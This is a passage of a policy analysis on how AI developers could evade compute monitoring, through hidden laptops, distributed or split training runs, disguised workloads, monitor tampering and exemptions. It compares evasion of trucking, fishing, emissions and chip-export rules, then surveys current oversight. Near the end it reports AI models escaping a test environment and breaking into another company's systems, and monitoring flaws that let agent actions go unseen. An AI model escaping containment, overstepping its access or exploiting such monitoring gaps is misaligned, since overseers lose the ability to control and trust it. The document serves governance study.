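Developers could avoid monitoring by working on a second laptop, which anyone working in AI can afford. Using one takes no extra time and leaves almost no physical evidence. An overseer might notice that an engineer's work laptop showed little activity, or that finished code kept arriving in the company's repository without the usual drafts and failed tests, and colleagues might know about the second laptop. But that laptop has none of the company's code, data or chips, so the engineer could work out an idea on it but would usually need other hardware to test it.

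The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would leave unregistered cost about half a million dollars, which a start-up could afford. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that rate, sixteen would draw about 21 kW, roughly as much as 17 average American homes, which is unlikely to stand out in an electricity company's records.

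The purchase is easier to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the data centres housing only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

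### Staying under the limits

A developer who trains a model just below a computing limit breaks no rule, so monitoring has no violation to detect. The developer has to either accept a weaker model or wait. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes ten times the limit today will fit under it in about two years.

Developers could illegally link several small clusters to exceed the limit, which would be much harder to notice than using one big cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer training one model within two years, using ordinary internet connections between many sites that were each too small for the draft treaty to require registration.

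| Size of run | Rule that applies at this size | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty's ban on training | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | Safety tests under the EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Transparency rules in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The costs exclude staff, buildings and electricity. Spreading the work also wastes computing, so the model in the bottom row would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the computing. That row is the least certain, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the figure in the top row and less than 0.5% of the figure in the bottom row.

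MIRI has since changed the draft treaty to cover clusters with a lot of chip memory as well as those with a lot of computing capacity. Rahman estimates that the change would raise the cost of the 10^25 run by about half and require about five times as many sites for an equally good model.

Spreading a training run across more sites makes it harder to hide, because it involves more invoices, leases and technicians. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that nobody could keep a distributed training network secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit each one. This argument is convincing for the largest runs but much less so for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs so few sites that a handful of people could run them.

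### Splitting a run between cloud providers

Developers can rent chips instead of buying them, but the provider then has a record of the work. The simplest way to keep any one provider from having the full record is to split the training run into a series of jobs at different companies, each continuing where the last one stopped. This costs little more than an ordinary run.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect this together. "Compute structuring" is their term for arranging AI work to avoid regulation, by analogy with breaking up bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit. Their method has three steps:

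1. Each provider compares a job with limits on its total operations, its speed and the traffic between its machines. A job that passes every limit counts as training, and one that passes only some counts as possible training.
2. The overseer adds up a customer's jobs from both groups if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
3. If the combined size or speed is too high, an inspector investigates.

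Developers could escape monitoring by splitting a large job into smaller ones, so the limit for single jobs has to be well below the legal limit. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, one suggestion is 10^24.

The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that they record basic usage data, verify their customers and share reports. It also assumes that developers want a model within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that a run below it took at least three years. A developer could still train that slowly, but the model would be out of date by the time the run finished.

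Investigating customers who rent enough chips to exceed a compute limit slowly works better for high limits than for low ones. Completing 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 2,600 H100s at 40% use, and few customers rent that many. Completing 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes about 26, so an overseer enforcing the draft treaty's 10^24 limit this way would have to investigate many ordinary customers. A treaty that slowed AI progress would also make slow runs more worthwhile, because old models would stay competitive for longer.

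The argument depends most on parallel jobs having to exchange a noticeable amount of data. Seferis and Fist say their method fails when the parts of a training run can train almost independently. The experiments they reviewed had cut the traffic about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters. They expected that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave detectable traffic at frontier scale. Since then, Rahman reports, developers have trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. The parts of that run still exchanged data, so the method hasn't failed yet, but the evidence for it has weakened.

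US cloud providers have no legal duty to verify their customers' identities or share that information with the government, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Without verified identities, one customer could appear to be several unrelated ones.

### Disguising the work

A researcher could easily describe a general-purpose experiment as a medical one, and only an expert who read the code and results would be likely to notice.

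Disguising a training run on the chips takes extra computing power, and a disguise may work only until the monitor has been trained on it. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested would stretch a typical 100-day run to between 139 and 323 days. A frontier company or a state could absorb that, but a start-up renting its chips might not be able to. The extra chip time would also show up in bills and electricity use.

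Seferis and Fist point out that a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs, so a large run will still exceed a limit on total operations. Large inference services will exceed it too, so the total can narrow the search for large training runs but can't identify them on its own.

### Interfering with the monitor

Tampering with the monitor is mainly an option for whoever controls the machines, usually a company or a state. Altering the monitoring software might take a few engineers some weeks, whereas defeating protected hardware takes specialists with physical access. Either could leave gaps in the monitor's reports or readings that don't match the electricity meter.

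The engineers would also know what they had done, and one of them could report it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI models, recounts that Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came out in 2015 after an employee defied supervisors and told regulators.

### Moving abroad

Developers could move their AI work abroad cheaply by renting chips in another country while their staff stay at home. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making cloud providers keep records for regulators, but warns that many countries would need to join because AI work could otherwise migrate to places with weaker oversight. Export controls don't yet solve this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a US bill, RASA, that would redefine exports to include remote access to chips, so that the government could require providers to check who was using them.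 For now, the evidence that a developer was renting chips abroad would mostly be payments and network connections to the foreign provider.

Moving the researchers is slower and harder to hide, because it involves resignations, visas and new offices. A large company could afford it, and so could a small team with a willing host. Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without being noticed. But if they moved openly to a country that refused to cooperate, overseers could no longer interview them.

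### Winning an exemption

Developers could seek an exemption, which would make the work legal and leave the monitor with nothing to report. Getting one takes lawyers, lobbyists and perhaps years, which favours big companies and governments. The application leaves a written record, but that helps only if outsiders can read it. *Certified Safe* cites Boeing, which in 2014 persuaded the US aviation regulator to waive one requirement for the 737 MAX and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the fraud.

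States could exempt themselves from monitoring. Barnett expects some would refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes. Rival states would then have no way to confirm that those sites held no forbidden work.

### How hard is it to hide?

*Certified Safe* rates each problem with licensing as shallow, blurry or deep. It rates secretly training a model above the limit as a shallow problem, and "perhaps the least concerning" of the obvious ways to evade the rules. It argues that few data centres can do frontier training, that cloud providers could check their customers' identities, and that auditors could inspect the big sites. Hardware costs would also deter most developers.

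Secret use of a model is rated "deep", the worst rating. A company could finish a supervised training run, copy the model and let its own engineers use it before the regulator had approved it. A chip monitor that detected only training would not flag this, because the company would be running inference.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) is much more pessimistic about hidden training. It starts from different assumptions and considers how governments could lose all ability to restrain AI development.

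| | *Certified Safe* | *The Closing Window* |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | License each new frontier model | Keep a worldwide halt possible |
| Who might cheat | US companies that need future approvals | Any developer, including a rival state |
| Computing needed for a dangerous model | So much that few data centres could supply it | Less every year |
| Location of the chips | Large data centres report to the government | Chips may spread until nobody can track them |

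The reporting duty in the last row ended when the 2023 executive order did, so part of the argument in *Certified Safe* no longer holds. *Certified Safe* and Barnett still disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The paper rates the shrinking computing requirement as a deep problem, and Barnett considers cheaper training almost impossible to reverse. He thinks subverted chip monitoring could be reversed, since governments could demand to see everything that runs on the chips or have inspectors confirm that they are switched off.

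Koopmanschap and Barten compared three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as violations came to need less computing, finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail. Satellites may become unreliable for detecting sites below 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which fits the draft treaty's estimate. Public sources can miss much larger sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing, and a single 100 MW site could power about 77,000 H100s.

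*Certified Safe* is probably still right about runs of 10^26 FLOP, because a secret run would cost billions and involve either thousands of sites or one very visible site. At 10^24 FLOP, evaders already have the advantage, and as costs fall they will gain it for larger violations too. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models this process and finds that controls that raise the cost of a capability delay its acquisition for a limited time, while the number of actors with a reason to acquire it keeps growing.

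### When evasion pays

A developer who thinks only about money will evade the rules if

gain − cost > chance of detection × penalty

If evading monitoring gains a developer 100, costs 20 and carries a penalty of 400, it is worthwhile when the chance of detection is below 80/400, or 20%. This assumes the developer keeps the gain after being caught. If the overseer also takes away the gain, the break-even chance falls to 80/500, or 16%.

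Small fines do little to deter evasion. California's SB 53 fines violations up to $1 million, so a company that expected to make $10 million from a single violation would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Losing the regulator's trust might hurt it far more. *Certified Safe* argues that a company facing slower or stricter approvals would soon fall behind its rivals, so only extraordinary circumstances would tempt it to cheat. A company might think it was in such circumstances if it believed it was about to build something immensely valuable.

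The chance of detection also depends on how long the work lasts. If an overseer has a 10% chance of catching a developer each month and the months are independent, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. Evasion would be worthwhile for a two-month project, where the chance is 19%, but not for a three-month one, where it is 27%.

The months probably aren't independent, because a monitor that misclassifies a job once will usually do so again, and the overseer can't retrain it on a disguise nobody has noticed. The table shows three cases, each with a 10% chance in the first month.

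| Assumption | Chance of detection over a year |
|---|---|
| Every disguise has a 10% chance of failing each month | 72% |
| Half of disguises never fail, and the others have a 20% chance each month | 47% |
| One disguise in ten fails in the first month, and the others never fail | 10% |

In the last case, evasion is worthwhile however long the project lasts. As with false alarms, a different kind of evidence would help more than running the same monitor again. A disguise that fools a chip monitor does not stop a technician from resigning, an accountant from questioning an invoice or an inspector from visiting.

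Developers can't escape monitoring just by finishing a run sooner. Rahman notes that a faster run gives investigators less time but needs more hardware, sites and money, all of which attract attention.

### Four kinds of developer

| Developer | Most tempting route | Likely cost | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Disguise research, use a model secretly or seek an exemption | Little money, but its future approvals are at stake | Employees, records that disagree |
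| Start-up | Use a small cluster or split work between providers | About $0.5 million to $30 million | Purchases, cloud bills, surprisingly good results |
| Hobbyist | Use a home computer | A few thousand dollars | Almost nothing, unless they publish |
| State | Build a hidden data centre or exempt military sites | Up to billions of dollars | Chip purchases, construction, defectors, foreign spies |

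A frontier company has the best access to forbidden methods and the most to lose. Its employees are the main threat to its secrecy, but that threat shrinks as AI agents take over the work. A start-up has less to lose, because it can't pay a fine larger than its assets. If its investors expect it to fail without a breakthrough, a large penalty may hardly deter it.

Hobbyists are the hardest developers to detect. For now, they are also the least important to catch, because one consumer PC would need between 240 and 800 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. They could pool their machines in what *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "decentralised" training, where a community contributes the chips and there is no central coordinator. But a project that recruits volunteers would be hard to keep secret.

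States have the most options. The need for electricity wouldn't necessarily expose a secret data center, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers could power 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle hide that many chips on the seabed. But large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance that this would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or performance. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and the state could pass off the digging as mining.

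Deterrence is also weaker against states, because no court can fine them. Barnett thinks a halt might in extreme cases need the threat of military force, which leaders might be unwilling to make. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but weak against states, because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. He considers chip registries and short-notice inspections moderately effective against states, and concludes that no single tool would defeat a determined state.

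## How often are other compulsory monitors evaded?

No government has made AI developers run monitoring software, so nobody has measured how often they would evade it. The closest evidence is on evasion by truck drivers, fishing crews, a carmaker, office workers and chip smugglers. It is patchy because successful evasion usually doesn't show up in the monitor's own records. Researchers can estimate a rate only when they have a separate source, such as roadside inspections or another country's customs figures.

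### Truck drivers

US truck drivers may work up to 14 hours a day, drive up to 11 of those hours, and must then take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Since December 2017, most have had to record their hours on an electronic device, under the rule that the Seventh Circuit upheld.

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller measured the effect of the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate by combining millions of driver inspections with all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018 (FreightWaves, *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*). In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, they write that the worst violations of the hours rule fell by about 36% shortly after the mandate, and by more than 50% once the regulator enforced it strictly. Inspectors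 still found some of these violations under strict enforcement.

The mandate had less effect on safety. The Department of Transportation had expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But accidents did not fall among small fleets and independent drivers, and their unsafe-driving violations rose relative to those of large companies. Scott attributed this to lost productivity under the mandate, which led drivers to keep to the limit the device recorded but speed to make up the time. The data covers only about nine months after the mandate began, so it can't show whether drivers later adjusted.

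Some drivers falsify the electronic logs too. During the 2025 Roadcheck, an annual inspection campaign, false duty records were the second most common driver violation, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*. Trucksafe, a trucking-compliance site, counts 332 violations for falsified logs, or 10% of the driver violations serious enough to take someone off the road. That 10% is not the share of drivers who cheat, which nobody knows. Some false entries are honest misunderstandings of the rules, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA’s annual Roadcheck blitz*, and some altered records carry no sign of editing. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that inspectors usually find it easier to spot a driver who hasn't logged in than a tampered device.

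Another weakness is that manufacturers certify their own devices. In December 2025 the regulator announced stricter vetting but did not require independent certification, according to Lockridge's *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (2025). The regulator has removed 79 devices from its approved list since January 2025, according to Transflo's *More Stringent ELD Requirements Are Here, and More Are Coming* (2026). Commercial Carrier Journal described a video of a driver phoning a dispatcher to have hours added to his clock. This case matters for AI because it shows an employer helping to falsify a record that the government relied on.

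### Fishing boats

Many fishing boats carry a transmitter that broadcasts their position to prevent collisions, and governments and researchers also use the signal to look for illegal fishing. Crews can switch the transmitter off. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022), led by Heather Welch of the University of California, Santa Cruz, found that apparently deliberate gaps in these signals hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. The data covers 2017 to 2019, according to National Fisherman's *New study reveals where fishing vessels disable identification devices*.

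The 6% could overstate cheating because it includes crews with legitimate reasons to switch off, such as avoiding pirates. It could also understate cheating because it excludes boats that never carried a transmitter, which are the equivalent of a developer's unmonitored second laptop. More than 40% of the hidden hours were in four hot spots, including areas near the waters of Argentina and West African countries, according to the Global Seafood Alliance. An average rate for AI developers could be similarly misleading if most of the evasion happened in a few companies or countries.

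This evasion was discovered because a boat that stops transmitting at sea and reappears days later leaves an obvious gap. An AI chip in a data centre normally runs around the clock, so it would also stand out if it stopped reporting, but a laptop that stopped reporting for a weekend would not.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that switched the pollution controls on during emissions tests and off on the road. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution for seven years, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU researchers help bust Volkswagen for pollution violations*. Carmakers' own tests of cars already in use had not indicated a problem, and neither had the US regulator's spot checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year.

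Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's evasion almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars sold in the United States could be clean. It hired West Virginia University's emissions centre, which tested three cars on the road and in the laboratory between March and May 2013, according to the centre's timeline (CAFEE, 2019). A BMW passed. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

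The researchers did not immediately conclude that anyone had cheated, because they thought the regulator might have allowed Volkswagen to use a special control device, according to Autoblog (2015). They submitted their report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults, and its engineers admitted the truth to California's regulator only in September 2015. The employee who defied supervisors in 2015 was therefore explaining results that regulators already had. The admission came about two and a half years after the first road test, even though the evidence was a large and repeatable physical measurement.

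Testing three cars was enough to expose about half a million because they all ran the same software. In the fishing case, by contrast, each captain decides separately. If a frontier company altered its monitor centrally, one good independent check might reveal the change on every machine, but all the company's reports would be wrong until someone made that check.

### Green Dam

The closest precedent for compulsory software on ordinary computers is a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort. In 2009 the Chinese government ordered manufacturers to supply it with every computer sold in the country after 1 July, according to the OpenNet Initiative, which studied internet censorship. The program monitored people's web browsing and other activity, and blocked pornography and politically sensitive material.

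*Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009), published by University of Michigan researchers less than three weeks before the deadline, found flaws that would let any website a user visited take control of the computer. Chinese users tested the filter themselves and found that it worked only on Windows and had no effect in Firefox, according to Global Voices. Users could therefore have evaded it by installing Firefox, which was free.

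Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* reports that software faults and widespread protests delayed the mandate. The government later gave up on making home users install Green Dam, so there is no evasion rate to report. The case does show that a very broad mandate can do badly in its first weeks, even under a government with few checks on its power. A monitor for 5,000 frontier researchers would face far fewer objectors and could have a better security review before installation, but it would still have to work on Linux and in every browser, editor and terminal they use.

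### Office workers

Employers' monitoring is usually compulsory for staff, though no law requires it. The evidence here covers rule-breaking in general as well as evasion of the monitor. Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and colleagues found in two studies that monitored employees were substantially more likely to cheat on a test, steal equipment or work slowly on purpose, according to downes.ca's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. They attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they are watched. According to EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, the effect was weaker when employees felt that their employer treated them fairly.

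The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues suggests that the effect is small. None of these studies involved a serious legal prohibition. Someone who takes a longer break because the boss has installed tracking software might not be more willing to break a law on AI research. But if monitoring made researchers feel that compliance was the overseer's job, they might also be less likely to report a colleague, and many verification plans rely on such reports.

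In May 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth-management unit after investigating claims that they were faking work. The bank's regulatory filings described "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024). Banking Dive reports that devices and programs that do this cost between $4 and $40. Nobody outside the bank knows how many other employees used one. An AI engineer working on a second laptop might give themselves away by leaving the work laptop idle. A $4 device would hide that from a monitor that only checked for activity, but it would be much less use against one that read the code.

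### AI chips

The AI industry has its own example of evasion, the smuggling of advanced chips into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's.

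Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. One started with indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate channels, which together alleged almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The other multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the quantities they handled. To get from the alleged cases to a total, Epoch AI had to assume what share of smuggling had become public. Its median assumption was about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range was 10% to 80%. The same allegations imply a total eight times larger at 10% than at 80%. The most careful estimate of evasion in AI therefore depends partly on a guess about how often evaders get caught, which an overseer would want to know.

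Other evidence suggests the total smuggled is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A smuggler would have to deceive both customs services in the same way to prevent such a mismatch. An earlier working paper, announced in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024.

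The largest criminal case also shows the risk of inspectors trusting the equipment they are shown. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme in which a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that an August 2025 audit counted 2,107 servers, which prosecutors say were dummies. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, security cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

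One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Another has pleaded not guilty and the third is still at large, so much of the story remains an allegation. Remote attestation would have made this trick harder, because a replica has no chip that can sign a reply. But the real chip could still reply over the internet from somewhere else, so the inspector would also need to check its location.

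In a second case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000, according to the reporting that Epoch AI used. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the US investigation began in 2024 and that the Commerce Department blacklisted the company in November 2026. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

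On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but had stopped selling to the company after it blocked some inspections (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Nvidia now plans to use tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). The blocked inspections were probably a better warning than anything in the shipping records, and an AI agreement could treat a refused inspection as a violation in itself.

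### Which AI developers would evade monitoring?

An overseer can't apply the 6% rate from fishing directly to AI companies, because the cases differ in ways that affect the rate. The table compares them with three kinds of AI evasion, using the costs from earlier sections.

| Who is watched | Number of parties | Gain from cheating | Independent check | Cost of escaping the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
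| Truck drivers | About 3.5 million | More paid miles | Roadside inspections | A phone call to a dispatcher |
| Fishing boats | Fleets worldwide | Illegal catch | Gaps in the signal | Nothing |
| Carmakers | A few large firms | Sales of cars that would fail an honest test | Road tests | Some engineering time |
| Chip buyers | Many, often through middlemen | Resale at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the price | Site inspections, trade figures | A warehouse and dummy servers |
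| AI researchers with small experiments | Thousands to tens of thousands | A better method, perhaps a lead over rivals | Very little | A laptop, or $0.5 million for 16 H100s |
| Frontier company hiding a 10^26 FLOP run | A handful | Possibly enormous | Electricity use, chip purchases, staff | About $3.8 billion |
| State hiding a large run | A few | Military or economic advantage | Foreign intelligence | Up to billions of dollars |

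The number of parties matters because a ban on dangerous research can fail after a single serious violation, whereas halving the number of exhausted truck drivers is worth doing even if many remain. If each party evades independently with probability p, then:

chance that at least one of N parties evades = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five frontier companies each have a 6% chance of evading, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. Among 5,000 researchers, that chance is over 99% if the rate is one in a thousand, and 39% if it is one in ten thousand. Colleagues influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent as this calculation requires, but no plausible correction would make it safe to assume that nobody in a group that size will cheat. If 5,000 researchers hid 6% of their work, the hidden work would equal that of 300 people working full time, slightly more than OpenAI credited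 in its GPT-4 paper.

Monitoring many people also creates customers for evasion tools. Millions of office workers support a market in $4 evasion gadgets, and truck drivers can buy logging devices that allow false entries. If a mandate covered only five companies, any that wanted to evade it would have to build its own tools, and the engineers who built them would know about the evasion. Someone would probably sell a way around a mandate that covered every software engineer, as in the widest version of Scher's estimate.

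**Small experiments and unwritten ideas.** Evasion looks likely. As with gaming cheats that run on a second computer, the monitor would never see the forbidden work, and nothing like a road test exists for ideas. Most researchers would probably comply, because they have jobs to lose and little to gain personally. Those who didn't would be hard to find, and some might not think they were cheating. An engineer who sketches an idea on a personal tablet to keep it out of a company log is doing roughly what a fishing crew does when it hides a good spot from competitors. Innocent behaviour like this would also make it harder to identify people doing forbidden work.

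States, and companies that a state protects, also seem likely to evade monitoring. The best evidence is chip smuggling, which continued despite prison sentences of up to 20 years for Americans who took part. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so sellers there had little to fear. A country that had signed an AI agreement would have more reason to stop its own companies from evading it than China has to enforce American export rules. The smuggling rate therefore probably overstates how much evasion to expect under a treaty that both sides wanted, though it may be about right for one that a government signed reluctantly.

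A frontier company in a country with strong enforcement seems unlikely to succeed in hiding a very large training run, because purchase records, electricity use or staff would probably expose it. This confidence rests on independent evidence rather than the company's character, since the Volkswagen case shows that respectable firms will cheat and that employees can keep quiet for years. If the overseer relied only on readings supplied by the company, the Volkswagen case would suggest that evasion was likely.

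**The same company disguising forbidden research as permitted research** is the hardest case to predict. The company would control the machines, could describe the work however it liked, and might gain months on its rivals. Outsiders could sometimes run a version of the road test by comparing a released model's abilities with the computing the company had declared, and asking for an explanation if the model was suspiciously good. But a legitimate improvement in training data could produce the same result, and outsiders can't run the test while the company keeps the model for its own use. Mild evasion, such as a generous reading of an unclear rule, seems more likely than not. A deliberate programme of deception seems much less likely, though seven years of false emissions tests are a reason not to rule it out.

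## What oversight is used instead?

As of December 2026, oversight of AI developers relies on auditors, outside evaluators, reports to regulators and staff who raise concerns. Much of it is voluntary. Nearly all of it is meant to find dangerous models or misbehaving AI agents, so it usually would not cover a researcher quietly testing a better training method.

### The White House accord

The main US measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of checking:

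- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor
- an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports

The companies agreed dates with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

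The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

An auditor can check whether a control works in practice and whether anyone fixed the last fault, which monitoring software on a laptop would not show.

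The government also tests models itself. Under the June executive order, it asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier version (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published the framework behind it as of October.

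Testing a finished model can reveal abilities that its developer never mentioned, but it comes late. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

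### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. The most detailed plan for such evaluators comes from Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. They recommend that evaluators cover at least three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents:** whether the company's monitors cover the important activity, recognise harmful behaviour and alert someone in time.
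- **Security controls and permissions:** what restricts the agents, and whether they can get around it.
- **Model alignment:** whether models behave as intended throughout training and use, and whether today's methods will still work on more capable models.

Secret research by people isn't on the list. The closest item is a suggestion that evaluators could later check whether companies keep any promises to slow development. The paper works through seven design questions:

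| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Agent monitoring, agent restrictions, alignment | All three, and more later |
| How do they get information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable internal staff |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they visit, if they can't stay? | By invitation, on a schedule, after incidents, unannounced | On a schedule, with extra visits after major changes or incidents |
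| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, the government | The employee, then the board, then the government if both fail |

The pilots suggest that outside testers can find flaws in a developer's monitoring. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the activity would probably go unmonitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The monitoring also missed every case in which one agent started another.

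That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes. More monitoring software by itself would not have solved the problem, because a monitor doesn't record the activity it misses.

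### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

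Critics say Accenture has other business to protect. It is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two companies also have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

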